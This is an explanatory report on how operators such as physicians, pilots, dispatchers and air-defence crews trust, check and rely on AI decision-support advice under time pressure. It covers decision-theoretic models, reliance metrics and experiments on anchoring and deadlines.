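# AI Decision Support for Urgent, High-Stakes Decisions: Trust, Checking and Adoption

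## Urgent decisions and the AI tools that advise on them

Decision support software informs or advises a person who makes a decision, rather than acting by itself. Alarms on hospital monitors and in cockpits are old, simple forms of it. Newer tools use artificial intelligence to estimate risks, condense incoming reports or propose what to do, and hospitals, armed forces, fire services and control rooms are adopting them for decisions that people must make in seconds or minutes. The operator is the person who receives the output and has to act on it, such as a physician, pilot, dispatcher or battle manager.

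These decisions combine danger, little time, and the risk of a serious mistake that often cannot be undone. The operator's position is better when any one of these is missing. A doctor choosing a treatment for a slow-growing tumour has time to ask a colleague, and a trader with five seconds to decide may lose money but puts no lives at risk. When all three are present, waiting can do as much harm as a wrong move. Officials at a crisis-management panel in the United Arab Emirates described one such case, reported by Khaleej Times in *'People make the call'* (2026). Operators tracking incoming threats had to delay an interception because there were civilians below. Firing at once would have endangered those civilians, but holding fire endangered anyone in the path of the threat.

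### Time required and time available

Ninety seconds is ample for silencing an alarm and very little for telling a hostile drone from a friendly aircraft. Time pressure is therefore a comparison. Time required is how long the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. Time available runs out when the harm occurs. Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, write the chance of failing simply for lack of time as

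*P*ₜ = probability that time required exceeds time available.

Crews differ and so do emergencies, which is why Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, treat both times as probability distributions and not as single numbers. People also fail when they have time enough: they miss a cue, misread the situation, choose badly, carry out the action wrongly or fail to coordinate with another team. Franklin and colleagues call the probability of such an error *P*꜀ and combine the two:

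probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *P*꜀)(1 − *P*ₜ).

An advisory tool can give good advice and still increase failures if it takes too long to use, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an operator has 60 seconds to respond, and response times are normally distributed, with a mean of 45 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. *P*ₜ is then about 7%, and if *P*꜀ is 5%, the operator fails about 11% of the time. A tool whose advice cuts *P*꜀ to 2% but takes ten seconds to read and assess raises *P*ₜ to 31% and total failure to 32%, nearly three times the original rate. If the same advice instead saved ten seconds of searching, total failure would drop below 3%.

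Researchers also express the comparison as a ratio, time required divided by time allowed. *Operator work load*, a test of three workload measures on a large interactive computer system, found that this ratio, calculated for each subtask, was a significant and easy-to-use measure, as was the operators' own rating of time stress. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* proposes, for simulated air traffic control, that the ratio determines both how loaded controllers feel and how well they perform. When the ratio is above one, the operator must leave some information unprocessed or miss the deadline.

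The time available for an urgent decision varies, and so does how clearly people can see the limit. At the air-defence post, Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the UAE's National Operations Center, said that response teams often had just 90 seconds to act on missile and drone threats. At a nuclear fuel facility, Franklin and colleagues give a worker 60 seconds to get away after noticing a release of hazardous material such as uranium hexafluoride. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a house fire in which an officer directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, grew uneasy and ordered his crew out. The floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The real fire was in the basement, and the officer had not known that his time was limited. Trauma teams and flight crews can face the same difficulty, since the condition of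 a patient or an aircraft may worsen without showing how many minutes remain.

### How experts decide at this pace

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide at work, found that fire commanders almost never used the textbook method of listing options, scoring each against weighted criteria and choosing the highest total. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, where the officer could have acted differently. Officers took under a minute to decide at 78% of these points. At 127 (81%), they recognised the situation as a familiar type and responded in the usual way for that type. They compared options at only 18 (under 12%), and eight of those came from one oil pumping station fire, which took almost a week to contain and was outside the local crews' experience.

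A commander may decide quickly even when he has time to wait, so Klein and colleagues rated time pressure separately from speed. They judged that at 61% of the decision points, the commander was about to lose control of the fire or a life was under threat.

They built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes the model at three levels. At the simplest level, the decision maker recognizes the situation as a familiar type and so knows what to expect, which cues to watch, which goals are sensible and what action is usual. One firefighter insisted that he never made decisions. He had gone into a burning house because attacking the fire from outside would have driven it deeper in, and he had not considered any alternative.

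At the second level, something violates the decision maker's expectations, and they have to find a new explanation for what is happening. The officer whose floor collapsed had noticed that his water was not taking effect and that the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. This combination did not fit the house fires he knew. Klein and colleagues attribute his response to that mismatch, though he credited a "sixth sense".

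The third level explains how someone can evaluate an option with nothing to compare it to. The commander imagines carrying it out. If it works, he does it, if it nearly works, he alters it, and if he cannot fix it, he drops it and thinks of another. He takes the first option that will do, which may not be the best one.

The evidence has weak points. The officers were recalling events, some of them more than five years old, and people have limited insight into their own thinking. The researchers often had to infer the alternatives and sometimes suggest them to the officer. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. However, the interviewers probed first for rules and deliberate comparison, and accepted another description only when that failed. This should have made the result they got less likely.

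The study's larger limit for tool designers is that it describes how commanders decided, but not whether they decided well. Klein later examined 25 decisions that had been labelled poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause. A smaller number came from a lack of timely information, and in others the decision maker had the information but explained away each warning sign. Software can clearly help with timely information. It is much less clear whether it can make up for a lack of experience, because inexperienced operators are also less able to notice when the software is wrong.

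### What the tools put out

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Decision support does not control the process, but it can do much of the work in the earlier steps. It helps to sort the tools by what they give the operator, because that determines how much thinking the operator still has to do.

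| Output | Example | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A tone when blood pressure falls below a limit | Finding out whether the alarm is true, what caused it and what to do |
| Risk score | A percentage chance that a patient is bleeding internally | Deciding how high a score warrants action, whether it fits this patient, and which action to take |
| Synthesis of information | Sensor tracks and reports merged into one picture or summary | Noticing errors and omissions, recognising the situation, choosing |
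| Recommendation | A label such as "hostile", or a proposed treatment | Accepting or refusing it, with or without a check |
| Generated course of action | A plan with steps, units and timings | Judging whether each step is feasible, whether the plan serves the aim, and what it takes for granted |

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) built two experimental tools, one that gives a recommendation and one that gives a synthesis. The first compares two photographs of a face and outputs "match" or "mismatch", and the screener must decide whether to believe it. The second summarises and categorises documents for an intelligence analyst, who still has to find the threat and write the report but works from material the software has already selected.

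Further down the table, the software does more, and the operator's work shifts from finding an answer to judging one. Judging is not always quicker. A plan with six steps can fail at any of them, and a commander who did not draw it up may not know which step is weakest.

In Klein's model, an alarm or a merged picture would supply cues, and the expert would still do the recognising. A single recommendation would replace the first option the expert would otherwise have thought of, and the operator could test it as usual by imagining it carried out, provided he or she had first understood the situation. A tool that offers several plans gives the operator a task that the commanders Klein and colleagues studied did not perform in their own work. The study had a category for commanders who received options from an outside source and picked one, but none of the 156 decision points fell into it.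 This does not prove that commanders would choose badly from a list, since hardly anyone was giving them lists in 1985. Klein also told his 1995 audience that decision aids built around formal comparison had been largely ineffective, though he gave no figures.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in response to the advice, which researchers measure by observing decisions rather than asking for opinions.

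Lee and See describe a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs about a tool shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In an emergency, circumstances may not allow it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust automation and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Operators also sometimes follow a tool they doubt because they have no time to do anything else.

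In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, and they say false alarms commonly cause it. For advice on a particular decision, over-reliance can be defined more narrowly as following wrong advice, and under-reliance as rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Salehi and colleagues cite a case of over-reliance from the Iraq war, in which operators of the Patriot missile system approved its recommendation to attack aircraft that turned out to be American and British.

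Authors differ in how they use terms related to trust. Lee and See use "overtrust" for an attitude, that of trusting a system beyond its capabilities. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, use it for the act of relying on a system when one should not. They also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and note that people often trust untrustworthy systems.

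Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It is a way of thinking, whereas over-reliance is a result. A physician who accepts a tool's correct diagnosis without looking at the patient shows automation bias, even though no harm follows. If a physician examines the patient carefully but is misled by the evidence and follows wrong advice, that is over-reliance without automation bias.

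Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is, and a tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to its reliability in a particular case. Salehi and colleagues' face-matching software was right about 95% of the time on its test data but about 56% of the time on a deliberately difficult set of photographs. A screener who relied on the first figure for a hard pair of faces would have been trusting software little better than a coin toss. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability. In an emergency, resolution matters more than a correct overall impression of the tool, because the case may well be unusual.

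High trust does not guarantee good decisions. Salehi and colleagues had 177 experts try versions of their two tools. Some versions had many features meant to make a system trustworthy, such as information on its sources and uncertainty, and others had few. The versions with more features generally earned higher ratings, and higher trust went with higher ratings, but the researchers warn that higher ratings may not mean that person and machine perform better together.

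### Buying, using and relying

"Adoption" can mean that an organisation has bought a tool, that its staff switch it on, or that the tool's output changes their decisions. Staff may not switch on a tool their organisation has bought, and they may switch it on without its output changing their decisions.

Buying goes wrong when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who perform it. Parasuraman and Riley call this abuse of automation, and observe that it promotes both misuse and disuse later. Operators may also reject equipment after it is installed, as Lee and See recall happening with automated controllers in paper mills. For emergency services, the timing of introduction matters too. Oleksandr Balanutsa, a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister, told the panel in the Emirates that his country had learned the hard way to integrate AI before a crisis,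 because during one "you don't have time to test systems".

Reliance is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. A dispatcher may keep a risk score on the screen all day and never act on it, and purchasing records and log-in counts would look the same if the dispatcher had followed the score on every call. More reliance is also not always better. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* used their automated navigation system as intended, but when it malfunctioned they failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

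## When an operator should follow, check or overrule the AI

An operator who receives advice can act on it at once, check it first, or use their own judgement instead. The best choice depends on how likely the tool and the operator are to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much harm each second of delay does. The simplified calculation below combines these factors, using invented figures. It was worked out for this report and is not an established rule. No operator could do it during an emergency, but it shows which quantities matter and how large they have to be before they change the decision.

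### Following the advice or judging alone

Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *q* the chance that the operator's own judgement is right, *L* the loss from an error and *d* the loss from each second of delay. An operator who follows the advice expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. One who judges alone, and takes *t* seconds longer to do it, expects to lose (1 − *q*)*L* + *dt*. Following is better when the first is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

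*q* − *p* < *dt*/*L*.

Suppose the operator loses 100 points for an error and 0.2 for each second of delay, so 500 seconds of delay do as much harm as one error. If judging alone takes 30 seconds longer, *dt*/*L* is 0.06, and the operator should follow the tool unless their own judgement is more than six percentage points more likely to be right. For a fire commander who recognises the situation at a glance, *t* is close to zero, so the choice depends only on whether *p* or *q* is larger.

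Following this rule can increase the number of mistakes. Take a tool that is right 90% of the time and an operator who is right 95% of the time. Judging alone loses 5 points to errors and 6 to delay, or 11 in total, while following the tool loses 10. The operator should follow it, even though this doubles the error rate. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who sees AI advice and then chooses how much more information to gather. It separates the quality of the final decision from the burden of gathering information, and works out when advice makes the decision itself worse. An emergency service that counted only errors could wrongly conclude that its staff were relying on the tool too much, when the time they saved outweighed the extra mistakes.

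### When a check is worth the time

A check helps only if the advice is wrong, the operator catches the error, and the operator then finds the right action. Checking therefore pays when

(1 − *p*) × chance of catching the error × chance of correcting it × *L* > *d* × checking time.

This example keeps *L* at 100 and *d* at 0.2, and assumes that a check catches 60% of errors and that the operator corrects 80% of those. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100, or 4.8 points, which equals the loss from 24 seconds of delay. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, it equals the loss from less than 5 seconds. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile with the first tool but not with the second.

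The assumed chances of catching and correcting an error multiply to 0.48, which may be too high. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because some participants may have known the answer without checking. Using 0.4 in the formula shortens the longest worthwhile check from 24 seconds to 20 for the less reliable tool, and to 4 seconds for the more reliable one.

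A check is also useless if its result would not change what the operator does. If a pilot will pull up at a terrain warning whatever the instruments show, the pilot gains nothing by reading them first. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves an equivalent result for AI agents deciding whether to act on a stored memory. If the agent would make the same choice whatever the check showed, verification uses resources without any benefit.

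Two of the simplifying assumptions matter a great deal in practice. The first is that every error does equal harm. An air-defence crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft may do far more harm than one that lets a drone through. If the first mistake loses 1,000 points and the second loses 100, a "hostile" label from the 98% tool justifies a check of up to 48 seconds, while a "friendly" label still justifies less than five. The second assumption is that harm grows steadily with delay. If there is a deadline instead, a check that would run past it is worthless.

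### Checks that reject good advice

Checking can also cause errors, which the analysis so far has ignored. An operator may misread a screen, or find a discrepancy that means nothing, and reject correct advice. Let *f* be the probability that checking correct advice leads to a wrong action. This reduces the benefit of a check by *pfL*, and the reduction is larger for a more reliable tool because more of its advice is correct. The table gives the longest check worth making, in seconds, using the same figures as before.

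| Tool is right | Check never spoils good advice | Spoils 2% of it | Spoils 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 120 | 115 | 108 |
| 90% | 24 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 12 | 2.5 | None |
| 98% | 4.8 | None | None |

"None" means that the check does harm even if it takes no time. With the 98% tool, this happens once the operator wrongly overrules about 1% of the correct advice, though the same error rate hardly matters with a poor tool. Telling operators to check everything can therefore make a very reliable tool less safe.

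When a check turns up something odd, the AI's advice is less likely to be right, but the operator should overrule it only if the alternative has become more likely. Suppose the check catches 60% of wrong advice but also casts doubt on 10% of right advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations from the tool that is right 90% of the time, the operator will doubt 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so most of the doubts are mistaken. If there are only two options, an operator who overrules the tool at every doubt will be right 870 times, compared with 900 for one who never checks.

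### Right on average, wrong in the case at hand

The calculation treats *p* as a single number, but a tool's accuracy can vary with the case, as the face-matching software's did. If one case in ten is rare, a tool that is right 95% of the time on routine cases and 50% of the time on rare ones is right 90.5% of the time overall. An operator who expects 90.5% accuracy on every case is calibrated on average, but trusts the tool slightly too little on routine cases and far too much on rare ones.

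An operator who relies on the average figure will value a check at about 23 seconds of their time, and so will never make one that takes 30. Skipping the check is correct in routine cases, where it is worth 12 seconds, but a serious mistake in rare cases, where it is worth 120. Rare cases make up a tenth of the workload but account for more than half of the tool's errors.

Whether overruling the tool helps also depends on which cases the operator chooses. Suppose an operator judging alone is right 85% of the time on both routine and rare cases. Always following the tool gives 90.5% right decisions. Following it on routine cases and judging alone on rare ones, which are a tenth of the total, gives 94%. An operator who judges alone equally often, but in cases picked at random, gets just under 90%, slightly worse than always following the tool.

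Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish these two failures. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. They then calculate the best score a perfectly rational person could get by choosing between the two answers. They split a real person's shortfall from that score into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

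Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which crowd workers answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The workers did follow the AI more than they should have, but this caused very little of their loss in performance, and nearly all of it was discrimination loss. The main analysis probably overstates discrimination loss, because it compares people with an ideal decision maker who in effect knows how every case turned out. A second analysis grouped similar cases to avoid this, and the conclusions held.

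If that pattern carries over to emergencies, advice such as "trust the system less" would not help much, because operators would need to know which cases the tool gets wrong. Telling people a tool's overall accuracy may still help. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people told the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people shown a heatmap explaining its answer. But that AI consistently outperformed the people it advised, so they had little to gain from disagreeing with it.

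An operator's first impression can help identify doubtful cases. Suppose there are two options, the tool is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the tool is right about 97% of the time and a check is worth six or seven seconds. When they disagree, the tool is right only 69% of the time and a check is worth 74 seconds. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Both may get an unusual case wrong, and then agreement is much less reassuring than these figures imply.

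### Measuring reliance

To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The standard method is the judge-advisor set-up, in which the participant answers, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this method to research on advice between people. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures of reliance and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind.

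The simplest measure is the *over-reliance rate*, the share of wrong advice that people follow. It can be misleading because it includes mistakes people had already made before seeing the advice. Suppose a dispatcher makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and the tool is wrong on ten of them. In four of the ten, the dispatcher had already chosen the same wrong answer, and in three more they switched from the right answer to the tool's wrong one. The over-reliance rate is 70%, although the tool caused only three of the seven errors. Raees and Papangelis also give a version that counts only right answers changed to wrong ones and divides by all the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. If there were 20 such cases, the same dispatcher's rate would be 15%. Rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

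In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two newer measures that cover only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) is among the papers that use them.

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer. A low value means under-reliance.
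- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. A low value means over-reliance.

The dispatcher's first answer was right in six of the ten cases where the AI gave wrong advice. The dispatcher kept that answer in three of those six, so the relative self-reliance was 0.5.

Both numbers are needed to describe someone's behaviour. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave crowd workers AI advice that was right 70% of the time on each of two tasks. Those who used a single AI to help predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 scored 0.59 on relative AI reliance and 0.49 on relative self-reliance. Others, who predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, scored 0.36 and 0.73. The second group was much more reluctant to take the advice, so it missed more of the AI's corrections but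 accepted fewer of its errors. Each group had only about 30 people, and individuals varied widely.

A design change can improve relative AI reliance but worsen relative self-reliance, or the reverse. When Tsuchiya and Baba showed people three AIs in the income task, relative AI reliance was 0.90 when all three agreed and 0.46 when they split, while relative self-reliance was 0.21 and 0.60. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) similarly found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the plausible range for the fall in relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6%. A vendor who reported only relative AI reliance would hide this kind of fall.

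Neither measure covers the cases where person and tool make the same mistake. These could be among the worst cases in an emergency, because a crew that has misread the situation has little reason to check further once the tool gives the same answer.

Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection to scoring reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. A dispatcher who follows a wrong recommendation from a tool that is 98% accurate has over-relied by the usual definition, yet may have made the best choice available. A single instance of over-reliance is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement. They would also weigh each mistake by its expected loss, so that choosing the AI's judgement over one's own is a small error when both are about equally likely to be right and a large one when the AI is clearly less likely to be.

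For numerical advice, such as a risk score, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A physician might put the chance of internal bleeding at 20%, see an AI score of 60% and move to 35%. That is 15 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the score, so the physician gave the advice a weight of about 0.38. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of about 0.38 for one of the AI advisers in its forecasting experiment. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate the score and the physician are.

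None of these measures fits a tool that drafts a whole course of action, because a commander may keep some steps and change others without first giving an answer of their own. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how many steps the person would have needed without the tool and calculating the fraction saved. If a plan would have taken ten steps and took six, the score is 0.4. In a test with 40 software developers, those given one hour for a task had higher scores than those given four (0.451 against 0.308). Neither the share of AI-written code that developers kept nor the workload they reported differed reliably between the groups. The method's main weakness is that researchers have to simulate the work the person would have done without the tool. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps plausible, but these were coding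 steps, and a battle plan may be harder to simulate.

### Trust ratings and behaviour after an error

Asking people whether they trust a tool is much easier than setting up any of these measurements, but the answers are a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its recommendations more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Among Haduong and Smith's 302 participants, who also judged hotel reviews, those who expressed more trust in the AI tended to have lower relative AI reliance and higher relative self-reliance, the opposite of what one would expect.

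*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews how researchers have studied trust when something is at stake. Most of the studies measured trust as an attitude or as willingness to use the tool. Few measured how behaviour changed after the tool made a mistake. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors, and it found that people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. None included a formal calibration analysis, which compares people's reliance with the tool's performance over time.

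This review covered only six studies from one database, at least two of them about ChatGPT, and left out work that dealt only with clinical workflow. Most of the experiments told participants about a risk without exposing them to it. The gap the review identifies also appears elsewhere, though. Raees and Papangelis selected studies because they measured behaviour, but found that most treated each decision separately and few tracked how reliance changed over time. Twenty of their 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers.

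People can trust a tool less and still be right to follow it, because trust can fall by degrees, whereas following a recommendation is often a yes-or-no choice. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time alone sees a tool fail and lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 80%. If they have no way to check its recommendations, they should keep following them. Klingbeil and colleagues' result therefore doesn't by itself show that people were slow to learn, although Fike and colleagues do classify what persisted in that experiment as over-reliance. To separate stubbornness from good sense, a study has to record each decision the person makes, how accurate they are without help, and how accurate the tool is before and after it starts to fail.

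## What time pressure does to reliance on advice

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people estimate something uncertain by starting from a first value, the anchor, and adjusting away from it. People usually adjust too little, because adjusting takes effort and they tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. A deadline could make them stop sooner. An operator who sees the AI's answer first would then stay close to it, and one who has already formed a judgement would stay close to their own. A deadline could therefore raise or lower reliance on advice, depending on which answer came first.

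### How a deadline could work in both directions

Suppose a physician would put the chance of internal bleeding at 20% without help, and at 40% after fully weighing an AI score of 60%. Suppose also that the physician adjusts by one percentage point per second. With unlimited time, the order makes no difference, since the physician reaches 40% from either side in 20 seconds. With only ten seconds, a physician who starts from the AI's 60% gets as far as 50%, and one who starts from their own 20% gets to 30%. The deadline has changed the weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.75 in one case and to 0.25 in the other. (These figures are invented.)

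Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. To choose between two answers, a person multiplies three ratios, each of which measures how strongly something favours one answer over the other:

odds = (evidence)ᵅ × (AI output)ᵝ × (prior belief)ᵞ.

For a rational person, all three exponents equal one. In anchoring, β, the exponent on the AI's output, is greater than one, so that output counts for too much and the other two ratios count for less. For example, suppose an air-defence crew has no prior leaning and its own evidence favours "friendly" by four to one, but the AI's label favours "hostile" by three to one. A rational crew would favour "friendly" by four to three. If β is 2, the label counts as nine to one, and the crew chooses "hostile".

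A crew can reach the same wrong answer without bias. Suppose its four-to-one evidence consists of two independent cues, each favouring "friendly" by two to one, and there is time to read only one. The odds are then three to two for "hostile", so the crew is right to follow the AI given what the crew knows. Finding more reliance under time pressure is therefore not enough to show anchoring. Varying whether advice or judgement comes first helps to separate the two explanations, because missing information should affect reliance in either order.

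### Advice before judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people recruited online chose medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules for working out the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, each with a short explanation. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown that turned red at zero, though participants could carry on after that.

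In the larger of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes, either with the countdown throughout or without it. Players scored one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the less effective one. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was not the best.

| When advice appeared | Over-reliance, without and with countdown | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
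|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 86 and 44 | 0.66 and 0.51 |
| Before the player's answer | 41% and 59% | 76 and 41 | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| After the player's answer | 36% and 44% | 79 and 55 | 0.79 and 0.76 |

When the advice came first, the countdown raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) and nearly halved the time per puzzle. The average score fell by only 0.03, partly because half of the recommendations that counted as errors were for medicines that worked. For players without an AI, the average score fell by 0.15. For this task, following the AI more under pressure mostly saved time, with little loss in score.

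The pattern fits anchoring, but the evidence that time pressure had a larger effect when the advice came first is weak. Over-reliance also rose by eight points when the advice came second. The difference between the two rises is ten points, with a standard error of about 8.5, so it could easily be chance. The experiment does establish that players under pressure over-relied more when the advice came first than when it came second.

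The smaller experiment, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase. Its players alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 56% with the countdown and 51% without it (p = 0.13). Players who had worked against the clock tended to keep working fast after it disappeared, which would have hidden some of the effect, so Swaroop and colleagues ran the larger experiment. An operator might also carry habits from a rushed period into a quiet one.

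Rastogi and colleagues studied the effect of giving people more time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged students' performance while seeing an AI's prediction. With longer to decide, they were better able to move away from the prediction when they needed to. The researchers then gave people more time on cases where the AI was less confident, and showed them its confidence. This helped people reject wrong predictions made with low confidence, but overall performance was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time.

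*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people who chose how long to think. Those who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong, but also more likely to reject correct advice. This is only an association, since people may have taken longer over cases they already doubted. Still, it suggests that extra time makes people rely less on the AI without making them better at judging when to rely on it.

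Not every experiment found that people rely more on early advice when rushed. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, either alone or with an automated aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance just as it did for people working alone. If rushed people had relied much more on the highly reliable aid, it should have protected their performance. An earlier experiment by Rice and Keller, described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, did find this protection. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under pressure followed it and did as well or better.

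The disagreement may depend on how much people's reliance could still increase. A deadline can't add much if someone already follows an aid almost every time. Swaroop and colleagues found something like this limit. Without the countdown, players over-relied more on early advice when it appeared on only some of the puzzles, but with the countdown, how often it appeared made no significant difference.

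### Judgement before advice

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing. A deadline can then shorten the time to study the case before answering, the time to reconsider after seeing the advice, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. People generally stuck to their first answer but followed the AI more often when they had longer to make the final decision, as anchoring on one's own answer predicts. The effect of having less time to study the case varied by task.

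Advice can be more useful to people who have less time to look, because their own answers are weaker. In Rieger and Manzey's other experiment, people saw the aid's advice after they had inspected the luggage. This time, the 4.5-second limit worsened performance only for people working without the aid. Even so, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only viewing time. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether the photographs were of the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the decision of a facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their decision in 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing and in 14.8% after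 ten.

Much of that increase probably came from participants having more mistakes to correct. The published averages imply that their first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten, so they would have disagreed with the system more often after the shorter view. They switched in roughly 45% of these disagreements after two seconds and 42% after ten, a much smaller difference. This calculation assumes that participants were about as accurate on the trials the system got wrong as on the rest. Switching more often was also right on the whole, since assistance improved accuracy most in the two-second trials.

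Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors after viewing faces for two seconds than for ten, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds of viewing and by 31% with ten, so a larger experiment could find a real difference. Hua and colleagues ran an earlier version with easier faces, in which the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

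The effect of a deadline on reliance therefore depends on more than whether people answer before they see the advice. A dispatcher who has answered after hearing the whole call, and has five seconds left when the AI's advice arrives, will probably keep their own answer. One who answered after hearing only half the call has more reason to take the advice.

### Pathologists under a ten-second countdown

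*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 professionals who examine tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, on a task from their own work. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a figure laboratories need before genetic testing. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate and some explanation of it on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

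The AI's advice was on the screen while the pathologists made their second estimate, so if they anchored on it, the countdown should have drawn them closer to it. The average weight they gave the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). For a pathologist who estimated 20% alone and then saw the AI's 60%, this would mean a final answer of 41.6% instead of 39.2%. That difference is 2.4 percentage points, while the pathologists' unaided estimates missed the true figure by an average of 14 to 15 points.

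The size of the increase is also uncertain, as the reported test implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.11. Individual pathologists varied a good deal too. If their changes followed a normal distribution, about a third would have given the AI *less* weight under the countdown.

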